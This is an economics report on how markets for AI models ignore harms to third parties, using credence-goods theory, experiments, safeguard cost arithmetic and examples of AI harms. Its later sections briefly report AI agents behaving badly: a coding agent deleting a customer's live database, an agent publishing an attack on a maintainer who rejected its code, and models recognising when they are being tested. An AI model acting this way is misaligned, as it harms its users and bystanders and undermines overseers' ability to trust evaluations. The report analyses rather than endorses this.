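# Harms to third parties outside the buyer–developer contract in AI markets

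## What does the economics of hidden quality promise, and to whom?

When one company trains an AI model and another pays to use it, that use can harm people outside the sale, who may lose money, a job or their safety. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in the price. They also have a well-developed theory of a related problem: how markets work when buyers cannot judge the quality of what they buy. Its main result is that, under certain conditions, sellers will serve even these buyers honestly if the law holds sellers to adequate quality or buyers can check what they received. This result covers buyers, and whether it helps anyone else depends on the mechanism that keeps sellers honest.

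### The people around a sale

When a driver brings a car with weak brakes to a garage, the driver is the buyer and the garage is the seller. If the garage fits only new pads when the car also needs a new brake line, the driver has paid for a repair that does not work. If the car then hits a cyclist, the cyclist is a third party, someone harmed by the sale who has no contract with the seller. Any part of the cyclist's loss that neither the garage nor the driver pays for is an externality.

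Suppose an online shop pays to use a language model to write its software. The shop is the buyer, and the developer that trained the model is the seller. The code runs and the shop is satisfied, but a flaw in the code lets thieves copy the personal details of everyone who has ordered there. Those customers may have a contract with the shop, but they have none with the developer, so they are third parties to the sale of the model.

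Both sales involve a credence good, which is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs, often even after the purchase. A driver whose car runs again after a garage has replaced the engine still does not know whether an oil change would have fixed it. By contrast, buyers can inspect clothes in the shop, and they learn about a wine by drinking it.

### Why a model's quality can stay hidden

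A developer sells a model's dispositions along with its answers. Dispositions are settled tendencies, such as how often the model makes up a source when it has none, or how it responds to a request that would hurt somebody. The buyer sees only a sample of what those tendencies produce. Suppose a model writes a dangerous flaw into one program in 100,000. A buyer who orders 1,000 programs has about a 99 per cent chance of never receiving a flawed one, and would then see the same results as if the model never wrote the flaw.

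Users can miss a flaw even when it occurs. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, mention fluent answers with fabricated citations and programs that fail only in unusual cases, and note that users may find the mistake only after acting on it. Experiments suggest the same. Biermann, Horton and Walter, in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, gave 1,263 people an estimation task with advice from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, let people delegate decisions to a pool of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information on quality, participants delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them each system's accuracy helped them avoid the poor ones.

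These experiments concern accuracy, which a buyer has every reason to care about. The buyer probably has a harder time observing how a model's output affects third parties, because those effects need not show up in the buyer's own results.

The comparison with a garage is imperfect in two ways. A mechanic examines each car, but Zhang and colleagues concede that an AI provider may not tailor its service to each user. A developer may also know its model's rare behaviour only roughly. A credence good requires only that the seller know more than the buyer, but the theory below assumes that the seller's diagnosis is perfect.

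The term "credence good" also has two uses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. They use it for goods whose buyers do not know what they need but do notice how well the result serves them, such as car repairs. Other economists use it for goods whose buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, such as organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna or low-emission electricity. A model's disposition to avoid harming strangers looks more like the second kind, but the formal results that follow are about the first.

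### The model

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, reduced the visit to the garage to a few quantities. A buyer knows that something is wrong but not how wrong. With probability *h* the problem is major, and with probability 1 − *h* it is minor. The seller has a cheap treatment, which costs the seller *c* and fixes only a minor problem, and an expensive one, which costs *C* and fixes either. A working car is worth *v* to the buyer and a car that still does not work is worth 0:

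| | Buyer needs the cheap treatment | Buyer needs the expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer gets the cheap treatment | *v* | 0 |
| Buyer gets the expensive treatment | *v* | *v* |

The seller first posts two prices, *p* for the cheap treatment and *P* for the expensive one. The buyer looks at the prices and decides whether to come in, at a cost *d* for the diagnosis. The seller then learns what the problem is, treats it and sends the bill.

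This leaves room for three frauds. Undertreatment is supplying the cheap treatment to a buyer who needs the expensive one. Overtreatment is supplying the expensive treatment when the cheap one would have been enough. Overcharging is supplying the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. An AI developer with a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one could commit all three. It could run a hard legal question through the small model, run a trivial question through the large one, or run the small model and bill for the large one.

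The buyer can detect only undertreatment, because the car still does not work. In the other three cells of the table, the buyer gets *v* and cannot tell which of the three applies.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer then state four assumptions:

- Homogeneity: all buyers have the same probability *h* of a major problem and place the same value *v* on a solution.
- Commitment: once the seller has made a recommendation, the buyer goes through with treatment there and does not seek a second opinion.
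- Liability: the seller cannot supply the cheap treatment to a buyer who needs the expensive one.
- Verifiability: the seller cannot charge for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one, because the buyer can observe and prove which of them the seller delivered.

Their Proposition 1 is that under homogeneity and commitment, plus liability, verifiability or both, "market institutions solve the fraudulent expert problem at no cost", where the "expert" is the seller. No inspector is needed, and the buyer doesn't have to learn anything about cars. Prices remove the seller's incentive to cheat, though in different ways under liability and under verifiability.

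### How prices keep a seller honest

When only verifiability holds, the seller has to charge for the treatment it supplied, so its markup is *P* − *C* on the expensive treatment and *p* − *c* on the cheap one. If one markup is larger, the seller will supply that treatment to everyone, whatever the diagnosis. The seller gains nothing by lying only when the markups are equal, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that it then supplies the treatment the buyer needs.

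What pushes sellers towards equal markups is that buyers can see the prices and work out what they imply. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, go through a numerical case. Let *v* be 10, *h* one half, *c* 2 and *C* 6, with free diagnosis, and compare three sellers who each earn 1 per customer:

- One charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The markups are equal, so the buyer gets the right treatment, pays 5 on average and comes out 5 ahead.
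- Another charges 7 for the expensive treatment and less than 3 for the cheap one. This seller always supplies the expensive treatment, and the buyer is left with 10 − 7 = 3.
- Another charges 3 for the cheap treatment and less than 7 for the expensive one. This seller always supplies the cheap treatment, which works half the time, and the buyer expects 5 − 3 = 2.

A buyer who understands the incentives goes to a seller who charges the same markup on both treatments. A monopolist also chooses equal markups, because honest treatment creates the most value and the monopolist can keep that value by raising both prices together. With two or more sellers, each undercuts the others until the markups reach zero, so the cheap treatment sells at *c*, the expensive one sells at *C*, and buyers keep the whole gain from trade.

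Liability rules out undertreatment directly, since the seller must solve the problem. Without verifiability, the buyer still cannot see which treatment the seller used, so the seller can always bill for the expensive one. It has no reason to overtreat, because it collects the high price either way, so it uses the cheapest treatment that works. Buyers expect this and compare sellers only on the higher price. In effect, every visit has a single price, which competition drives down to the average cost of proper treatment, *c* + *h*(*C* − *c*), or 4 in the example. When liability and verifiability both apply, sellers are honest as long as the markup on the expensive treatment is no larger than the markup on the cheap one.

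If neither remedy applies, the seller always supplies the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. Buyers expect this, so they don't buy unless the price is very low.

The other two assumptions also matter. Under liability, the single price makes buyers with minor problems subsidise those with major ones. If second opinions are cheap, a rival can attract buyers with minor problems by offering only the cheap treatment at a lower price, and buyers then pay for more than one diagnosis. If buyers differ in how likely they are to have a major problem, a monopolist may diagnose some honestly and sell the rest the expensive treatment whether or not they need it.

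The least realistic assumption, at least for AI, may be that buyers know the seller's costs. A shop that subscribes to a language model rarely knows what an answer costs the developer to produce, and without *c* and *C* it cannot compute a markup. Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call the assumption very strong. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a later model by Hilger in which buyers cannot tell which sellers have which costs, and full honesty breaks down even though buyers can verify the treatment.

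### Whose loss is in the table

All the direct harm from inadequate quality is in the top right cell of the payoff table, where the buyer needed the expensive treatment but got the cheap one, and so receives 0 instead of *v*. The model's only other quantities are the cost of diagnosis, the seller's cost of treatment and the price, which the buyer pays to the seller. "At no cost" therefore means that the combined payoff of buyer and seller is as large as possible.

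The remedies work because undertreatment hurts the buyer, who therefore has a reason to study the markups, go elsewhere or demand compensation. Liability to buyers, the seller's duty to compensate its own customers for inadequate quality, shifts the loss from the customer to the seller, who chooses the treatment.

The liability assumption also defines appropriate treatment by the buyer's need. If the online shop wanted software that takes orders and payments, and the software does that, the developer has supplied sufficient quality in the model's sense. If the shop had also asked for code that keeps its customers' data safe, a leak would be a failure to meet the shop's need, but customers would be protected only to the extent that the shop had asked. The table has no row or column for the people whose data leaked or for the cyclist, so the model would need a separate term to count their losses.

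None of this is a mistake by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, who set out to explain how sellers cheat customers and needed only two parties to do so.

### The laboratory test

Five years later Dulleck and Kerschbamer, now with Matthias Sutter, tested the theory with 936 undergraduates and real money. Participants traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. As in the numerical example above, a solution was worth 10, the treatments cost 2 and 6, and half of all problems were major. Anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6. Liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and reputation could each be either present or absent, and the experimenters tested all 16 combinations. Reputation meant that buyers could recognise a seller they had met before.

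In the four versions without competition or reputation, theory predicts no trade when neither remedy applies and full efficiency when either does. Dulleck and colleagues found this:

| | Neither | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible trades that took place | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment, where the problem was major | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
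| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Buyer's average profit per round | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Efficiency here is the participants' average gain over the 1.6 they could have earned without trading, as a share of the largest possible gain. It combines the earnings of buyers and sellers, the only people with anything at stake.

Liability had nearly all the effects that theory predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Without liability, the average buyer would have been better off staying out of the market. Even with no remedy in force, though, 27 per cent of sellers supplied the right quality in all 16 rounds.

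Verifiability failed because sellers did not post the equal-markup prices on which the theory relies. Only about 4 per cent of offers had equal markups. The most common offer was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because, if the seller is honest, buyer and seller each earn 4 on a minor problem and 2 on a major one. But they also give the seller a reason to supply the cheap treatment to everybody, since it earns the seller twice as much.

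Equal markups did not guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 whichever treatment it supplies, while an honestly treated buyer with a minor problem earns 6. A seller who resents the gap can close it at no cost to itself by supplying the expensive treatment, and at those prices 38 per cent of buyers with minor problems were overtreated. Dulleck and colleagues think sellers' feelings about who earns what explain the result. Resentment does less damage under liability, because a seller who overtreats out of spite bears the extra cost and the buyer's bill stays the same.

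The verdict on verifiability is a little too harsh for markets with several sellers. Competition alone did not help buyers much. Without liability or verifiability, it raised trade to 73 per cent, but undertreatment also rose to 73 per cent and efficiency was only 13 per cent. Adding verifiability to competition raised efficiency to 34 per cent, and to 46 per cent when buyers could also recognise sellers. AI developers compete and buyers can identify them, so 46 per cent is probably a better guide to their market than 16 per cent. It is still less than half of the 96 per cent that liability achieved under the same conditions.

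Erlei and Meub repeated the experiment with copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model from November 2025, replacing students as both buyers and sellers. In single-round markets with liability, every buyer traded. With neither liability nor verifiability, buyers stayed out unless the experimenters had told the sellers to maximise the joint payoff of both sides. Verifiability gave erratic results. Buyers avoided the self-interested sellers, even though those sellers posted equal markups, and traded readily with sellers whose prices rewarded undertreatment, apparently because those prices were lower. The theory depends on buyers inferring a seller's motives from its markups, and this did not work among either the students or the language models.

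Liability was perfect in both experiments because the rules prevented sellers from providing inadequate treatment, so buyers did not have to prove anything or find a lawyer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer list obstacles to liability outside the laboratory. Some treatments fail by bad luck, so failure does not prove that the seller did too little. A patient may know that the pain persists but be unable to prove it in court. A repaired car may break down again weeks later for an unrelated reason, and a guarantee long enough to cover the original fault may encourage the owner to be careless. A shop would have much the same trouble showing that a language model's developer was at fault if it found a flaw in software the model had written a year earlier and its own staff had since changed a dozen times.

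## What happens to the result when the harm falls on someone else?

To add third parties to the payoff table, let *e* be the harm they suffer each time the seller uses the cheap treatment. This extension is the report's own illustration, not Dulleck and Kerschbamer's, and its figures are made up.

### The model with a third party in it

Suppose the online shop orders software that is worth *v* = 100 to it if it works. The developer can write it with a small model, at a cost of *c* = 20, or a large one, at a cost of *C* = 50. Three jobs in ten (*h* = 0.3) need the large model, and either model can do the rest. On any job, the small model leaks some of the customer records it works with, which costs the shop's customers *e* = 60 on average, while the large model leaks nothing. Assume that the leaks cost the shop nothing and that its customers cannot recover their loss from anyone.

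If the developer is liable to the shop, or the shop can verify which model did the work, Proposition 1 applies and the shop gets the model it needs for every job. The small model does the simple jobs, which make up 70 per cent of the total. This is right for the shop, because the large model would cost 30 more and the software would work no better. But using the large model for a simple job would spare the customers a loss of 60. Each simple job therefore creates a net social loss of 30, which averages 0.7 × (60 − 30) = 21 per buyer.

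Now charge the developer 60 each time it uses the small model. A job on the small model then costs it 80, against 50 on the large one, so it uses the large model for everything. The table compares the outcomes when developers compete:

| Average per buyer | Neither remedy | Liability or verifiability | Either remedy, plus a charge of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the shop | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of running the models | 20 | 29 | 50 |
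| Harm to third parties | 60 | 42 | 0 |
| Left for everyone together | −10 | 29 | 50 |

With neither remedy, the developer uses the small model for every job, and three jobs in ten fail. The shop still gains by buying at a price of 20, but its customers lose more than it gains. Protecting the shop helps its customers a little, because the hard jobs move to the large model and the harm falls from 60 to 42. The customers benefit only as a by-product, so the harm stops falling once the shop has what it needs.

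The charge raises the price the shop pays from 29 to 50, a cost of 21, and saves the shop's customers 42. It raises no revenue, because the developer avoids it by never using the small model. Proposition 1 counts only the payoffs of buyer and seller. The charge lowers their total from 71 to 50, so it makes things worse by that measure.

The market leads to the wrong treatment for minor problems only when the harm *e* is larger than *C* − *c*. If the leaks did only 20 of harm to customers, for example, the small model would still be the right choice for simple jobs, because avoiding that harm would cost 30.

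Society also has to know whom to charge, since it can internalise an externality only if it can trace the harm to an actor (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The same work describes an AI agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf, placing orders that affect a vendor, a rival's revenue and workers' safety, though none of these parties agreed to let it act. Only some of these effects belong in *e*, which here means a net loss to society. A worker's injury belongs because nobody gains from it, but a rival's lost sale is a sale for someone else. Economists call such effects, which run through prices, pecuniary externalities.

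### What a buyer will pay for

The same reasoning covers anything a developer might do to make a model less harmful, such as more testing, different training or a filter on its answers. Call this a safeguard. Suppose it costs *k* per buyer, saves the buyer *b* and saves other people *e*. Buyers get it only if *b* is at least *k*. Society gains from it if *b* + *e* exceeds *k*. The market therefore leaves out a worthwhile safeguard whenever

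*b* < *k* < *b* + *e*.

In the software example, the safeguard is using the large model, and *k* is 30. For a simple job, *b* is 0 and *e* is 60, so the shop will not pay for the large model. For a hard job, *b* is 100, so the shop insists on the large model, which also benefits its customers.

A safeguard might cost the developer 10, save the buyer 4 and save strangers 50. With perfect verifiability, the buyer can see and prove that the safeguard is there and will pay up to 4 more for a model that has it, so the developer would lose at least 6 by adding it. With perfect liability to buyers, a developer that leaves it out owes the buyer 4 in compensation, which is less than the 10 it would cost to add. Combining the two remedies changes nothing, because the buyer's whole loss is still 4. Both remedies can make the market account for all of the buyer's loss, *b*, including the part buyers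 used to overlook, but not for the harm to strangers, *e*.

For this test to be fair, *b* has to include every reason the buyer has to care about the harm. If the shop expects to lose customers after a leak, or to pay damages to the people whose data leaked, that expected cost is part of *b*. So is the value a conscientious owner puts on not hurting anyone. *e* then includes only the harm that neither the buyer nor the developer expects to pay for.

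Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar limit in a much more detailed model of the industry. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money through a damaged reputation or a penalty. Each agency therefore pays for extra safety training until further training would cost more than it saves. The developer pays nothing for accidents, but it also invests because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model. If accidents cost the agencies nothing, Tsoy's formulas imply that no one invests beyond the model's baseline. Investment rises if a regulator raises the fines for accidents.

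Tsoy also finds that fierce competition can lead firms to invest more in safety than would maximise "market welfare", which here means profits plus what consumers gain from their purchases. This measure does not directly count the harm that accidents do, so the result does not show that competition produces enough safety for third parties. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

### A price that is too low

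Even if developers adopted every worthwhile safeguard, some harm would usually remain, and people buy too much when the price leaves it out. Suppose a model costs 5 a month to run for each subscriber, and each subscriber's use costs strangers 3 a month that no safeguard can prevent. Competition sets the price at 5. Someone who values the service at 6 subscribes and gains 1, while strangers lose 3. The subscriber has no reason to complain, because the model is as good as promised. At a price of 8, which would cover the full cost, that person would not have subscribed.

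The market can also sell too little of a model, which happens when its use helps third parties on balance. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of an AI tool for scientific discovery, which may benefit society far more than it benefits its developer. Charging for the harms alone would make such a shortfall worse. They also point out that the aim is to take externalities into account, which need not mean reducing them to zero. A safeguard that costs 10 and saves everyone combined 6 is wasteful, regardless of whom it protects.

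### When the buyer is better off without the safeguard

So far the buyer has been at worst indifferent to the safeguard. How far a market falls short depends on whether a safeguard helps the buyer, hinders them or does neither.

Removing security flaws from the code a model writes helps both buyers and third parties. For example, a shop that uses the code avoids days offline, and its customers' data stays private. Buyers will pay for this up to the value of their own loss, and third parties benefit for free. How often the two groups' interests coincide like this is an empirical question.

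Other safeguards help only outsiders. For example, a developer can test whether a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen before releasing it. An accountancy firm that uses the model for tax returns gets the same tax returns whether or not the developer runs the test. The firm's *b* is zero, so any cost is too much unless its partners care enough about strangers to pay. Proof that the developer ran the test would not change what the tax returns are worth to the firm.

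Some safeguards, such as refusals, make the product worse for the buyer. If someone asks an image generator for a nude picture of a former partner and it refuses, the refusal protects the former partner but leaves the buyer without the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, uses intimate images made without consent as its example of a market failure, because the cost of developing the product does not include the harm to victims. Refusals also make the product worse for honest buyers, since a filter strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will also block some of a chemistry teacher's questions.

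For such a safeguard, *b* is negative. Suppose a filter costs the developer 1 to run, costs the buyer 5 in refused requests, and spares strangers 40 in harm. Society gains 34 from the filter, but the buyer and developer together gain 6 by leaving it out, because the buyer avoids the loss of 5 and the developer saves 1.

Better verification works against third parties when the harm falls on them. While buyers cannot tell which models refuse the most, they choose on price and general quality, and a careful developer may keep its customers. Once somebody publishes reliable refusal rates, buyers who dislike refusals can choose the model with the fewest. The accurate information makes these buyers better off by helping them find the less safe product. Liability to buyers does not help either, because these buyers object to the safeguard. The formal model defines adequate treatment by the buyer's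 need, so a refusal would count as undertreatment.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and was writing in a personal capacity, predicts in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that users who find one provider's rules too restrictive "can, and will, take their business to a competitor". He mostly welcomes this, because it pushes developers to build AI agents that are loyal to their users, and he relies on the law to rule out crimes. The prediction seems right, at least where switching is easy. But an agent that is loyal to its user serves *b*, and competition for users gives developers no reason to consider *e* except where the law puts a value on it. Competition can also discourage caution before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less careful rivals.

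### The argument as others have made it

Korinek and Balwit made an early version of this argument about AI. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. The system succeeds, political polarisation rises sharply, and the developer carries on. A remedy for poor quality wouldn't help, because the system did what its operator wanted and there is no defect to correct.

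In *The limits of liability* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024), Weil writes that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties, who get no say. He calls this the main market failure in AI risk. Another is that each developer has too little reason to do safety research, because rivals can use its good ideas without paying for them.

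Economists and lawyers have since reached similar conclusions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms keep the gains from deploying AI agents quickly while society bears the risk, so firms spend too little on checking what the agents do. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to misinformation, which nearly all generative systems can produce, and concludes that even a perfectly competitive market would not account for the resulting harm. In the model above, the conclusion holds even if some systems lack the flaw, because buyers would pay for a system's added safety only to the extent that it protected them.

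*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds a reason to expect less care when the victim is somebody else. A fully insured person still has an incentive to avoid their own injury, because money does not undo pain, but an insured firm lacks this incentive when its product injures strangers.

This difference remains even in a catastrophe large enough to kill the developer's own staff. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil accepts that destroying the world would be bad for the people who did it, but says they would not feel the full loss of eight billion lives and all future civilisation. In the terms used here, *b* is large for a safeguard against such a catastrophe, and *e* is billions of times larger. A developer that weighed only its own survival might therefore take a gamble that would be absurd if everyone's survival were counted.

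These authors reason from economic principle and examples. None has measured *b* and *e* across a range of AI safeguards, so Weil's "most" is a judgement about where the risk lies.

### Could the victims pay for safety themselves?

The argument fails for a safeguard if *e* is too small to raise *b* + *e* above *k*, because the safeguard is then not worth having. It also fails if *b* alone is at least *k*, because buyers then demand the safeguard for their own sake. Whether either condition holds has to be checked for each safeguard. A more general objection is that the victims could join the bargain.

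Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, made this objection with the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. A third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops each year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, he pays the farmer that $3. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, which he gives up if he keeps it. Either way the steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than that to him. If bargaining costs nothing, liability affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

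Bargaining would also solve the software example. The shop's customers lose 60 when the developer uses the small model on a simple job, and the large model costs only 30 more. Any payment from the customers to the developer between 30 and 60 leaves both sides better off, so the developer switches to the large model and the loss of 21 disappears without a charge. The customers would have to pay for their own safety, which may be unfair, but every safeguard worth its cost would be used.

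Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption, because people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate terms, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. He accepted that when smoke affects many people, dealing with it through the market may be costly, and government rules may do better. He also insisted that rules have costs too, and that it is sometimes best to do nothing. A gap between *b* and *b* + *e* therefore shows that a remedy could bring some benefit, but not whether a particular remedy is worth its cost.

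The victims of AI are harder to bring together to bargain with a developer than a polluting factory's neighbours. A person whose data will leak next year does not yet know it, or know which model wrote the code. Future victims would also have to check that the developer had added the safeguard they paid for. Buyers face the same problem of hidden quality, but these victims have never used the product. If a developer could earn money by agreeing not to release a dangerous product, others would have a reason to build dangerous products and ask for the same payment.

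A further difficulty arises when the harm falls on many people. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 million and would save 10 million people an expected loss of 1 each, making it worth ten times its cost. People who pay nothing are just as safe as those who pay, so each does best by letting the others pay.

Bargaining is easier among the companies and customers along a supply chain, and Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, applies Coase to them. If the law makes a gun shop pay for shootings, the shop can require its customers to buy insurance, which divides the cost between them. But this works only if someone in the chain owes the victims money and can pay it. A developer and its buyers have no reason to create that liability by bargaining with each other.

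Krier replies that AI will remove most of the cost of bargaining. In his main example, everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate in a split second. The agent of a family whose child has asthma signals a higher price for driving down their street. A delivery lorry's agent sees only that price, and either pays the residents a fee for clean air or takes another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition just as fast and name a single price for a factory's smoke. To stop people holding out for absurd sums, members would state their minimum privately, and software would combine these into one offer. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also expects AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, but leaves open the net effect on welfare. It concentrates on agents that search, negotiate and buy for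 consumers, who already know that they want to make a deal.

Cheap negotiation would probably help with harms such as lorry traffic and noise, where the route or address shows who will be affected. It helps less when the victims can't be identified in advance, and it doesn't remove the temptation to let others bear the harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines bargaining over a different externality, in which each firm that replaces workers with AI hurts other firms through the product market. A deal between a firm and its own workers cannot address that harm. A deal among all the firms could, but each would do better by staying out and automating anyway, so in that model the agreement collapses even if negotiation is free.

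Krier limits his proposal to exclude someone who intends to release a pathogen, who "is not a market participant to be bargained with". He leaves preventing such attacks to the state.

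## Which AI harms fall on people who bought nothing?

How much harm the market ignores depends on who gets hurt. If AI mostly hurt its buyers, *e* would be small, and liability to buyers could deal with most of the problem. Faivre and Cen, in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list eight effects of AI that may be externalities. They do not sort them by whether the buyer loses too, so the last column of this table is a judgement about the usual case:

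| Claimed externality | Who bears most of the loss | Does the buyer lose too? |
|---|---|---|
| False or invented output | Whoever relies on it | Yes, unless the buyer wanted something false |
| Bias in hiring, lending or health care | The people the system judges | Sometimes, for example by turning away a good applicant |
| Use or leakage of personal data | The people the data describe | Only if the data are the buyer's own |
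| Cyberattacks | Hacked organisations and their customers | No, the attacker gains |
| Lost jobs | Workers and public budgets | No, the employer saves money |
| Dearer electricity and water | Households near data centres | Only as one household among many |
| Emissions and electronic waste | The public, including future generations | Only as one member of the public |
| Catastrophe | Everyone | Yes, but the buyer's share is tiny |

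### Buyers, bystanders and the public

Some failures hurt the buyer directly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. Lemkin was the customer and bore the loss, so it belongs in *b*. He complained in public, and Replit's chief executive apologised and announced new safeguards, much as the theory of market discipline predicts.

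Other victims are strangers who can be identified after the event. Around the start of 2026, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users the sexualised images they requested of real people who had not consented. One product can also hurt both users and strangers. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes Florida's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT drove users to suicide and contributed to mass shootings.

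Some harms spread so widely that no single victim stands out. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The outlets lost readers and could probably measure the loss. But if some of them close, everyone in Turkey who benefits from a free press loses a little, including people who never read them. The advertisers who pay for Google's search engine may have lost nothing.

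### Attacks on strangers

In a deliberate attack, the user wants the model to harm outsiders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use programs that let AI agents search an organisation's systems for weaknesses, try to break in and learn from each failure. Security testers built this kind of software to probe defences with the owner's permission. The NCSC names Artex as the program getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

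These attackers often have no contract with the developer. The NCSC says they either run the programs on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or buy access from illegal resellers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no account to close.

The NCSC gave no number of attacks, but Japan has figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, counts the reports that involve unauthorised access:

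| 2026 | April | May | June | July | August | September | 1–16 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 166 | 163 | 185 | 212 | 235 | 303 | 830 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the average for April to June. The reports since April cover about 260 million personal records. That is more than twice Japan's population, which means many people must appear more than once. Four of the October leaks each affected more than 10 million people.

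How much of this is due to AI is uncertain. The commission's table does not mention AI. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says only that people think AI tools helped with many of the breaches. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thinks attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in, according to *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (ScanNetSecurity, 2026). More direct evidence comes from an investigation that found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used since October, most of them running Artex or similar tools (*Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*, The Straits Times, 2026).

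The number of reports also differs from the number of attacks. One attack on a cloud provider can expose the data of many client companies, and a company and its contractor may both report the same leak. But the table omits banks and telecoms companies, which report to other authorities. The figures are preliminary too. None of this seems likely to explain a ninefold rise, unless a few attacks on shared providers account for most of the October reports.

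Only the extra harm that AI causes belongs in *e*, because some of these break-ins would have happened anyway. AI could still lead to far more break-ins by letting attackers try many more systems in the same time. This would be true even if, as the NCSC says, none of the weaknesses are new, the tools give attackers no new abilities, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Organisations that left their systems open are partly to blame, but the customers whose data they lost had no say in how well those systems were defended.

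Models that make hacking easier also impose costs on people who are never attacked. Faivre and Cen count higher insurance premiums and spending on stronger defences among the social costs of these models.

### Accidents with agents

An AI agent can harm an outsider without anyone having planned it. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the free charting library Matplotlib, reported that an AI agent had published an article attacking him after he rejected code it had submitted. The harm fell on Shambaugh, who had not bought the agent and had no contract with the developer of its model, while the agent's owner lost at most a code contribution.

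The harm in that case was modest. An agent can do more damage when it controls money or machinery, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people have less chance to step in before an agent's mistake causes harm. In October 2023, for example, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. Allmendinger and colleagues record that Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. They attribute changes like this to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

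It is unclear whether accidents with software agents mostly hurt outsiders. An agent usually works on its owner's files and accounts, so one that makes mistakes will often damage those first, as Replit's did. The risk to others grows as owners let agents send messages, place orders and change systems that other people rely on.

### Catastrophes

If someone used a model to make a pathogen, or an AI system escaped human control, nearly all the victims would have had no part in the sale. Faivre and Cen list both as catastrophic risks and concede that estimates of their probability are speculative. Neither has happened, so the evidence comes from what models can do and how they behave in tests.

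Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Faivre and Cen point out that developers can benefit from claiming their models are powerful. This is a reason to discount what developers say about danger, but less of a reason to discount safeguards that cost them money and annoy customers.

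Instructions alone are not enough to make a weapon, however, and according to the same safety report, it is hard to tell how much the practical difficulties still hold back someone who has good instructions. Cyberattacks are only a partial guide. AI seems to have made known methods of cyberattack easier to use without adding new ones. In biology, making expertise easier to get would be worrying even without new methods, because a lack of skill has probably stopped many people who would otherwise try.

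Evidence on loss of control is also mixed. The safety report judged in February 2026 that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed to cause it, though they were getting better at relevant tasks such as working on their own. Models have improved quickly since, so that judgement may be out of date. The report also found that models more often recognised when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

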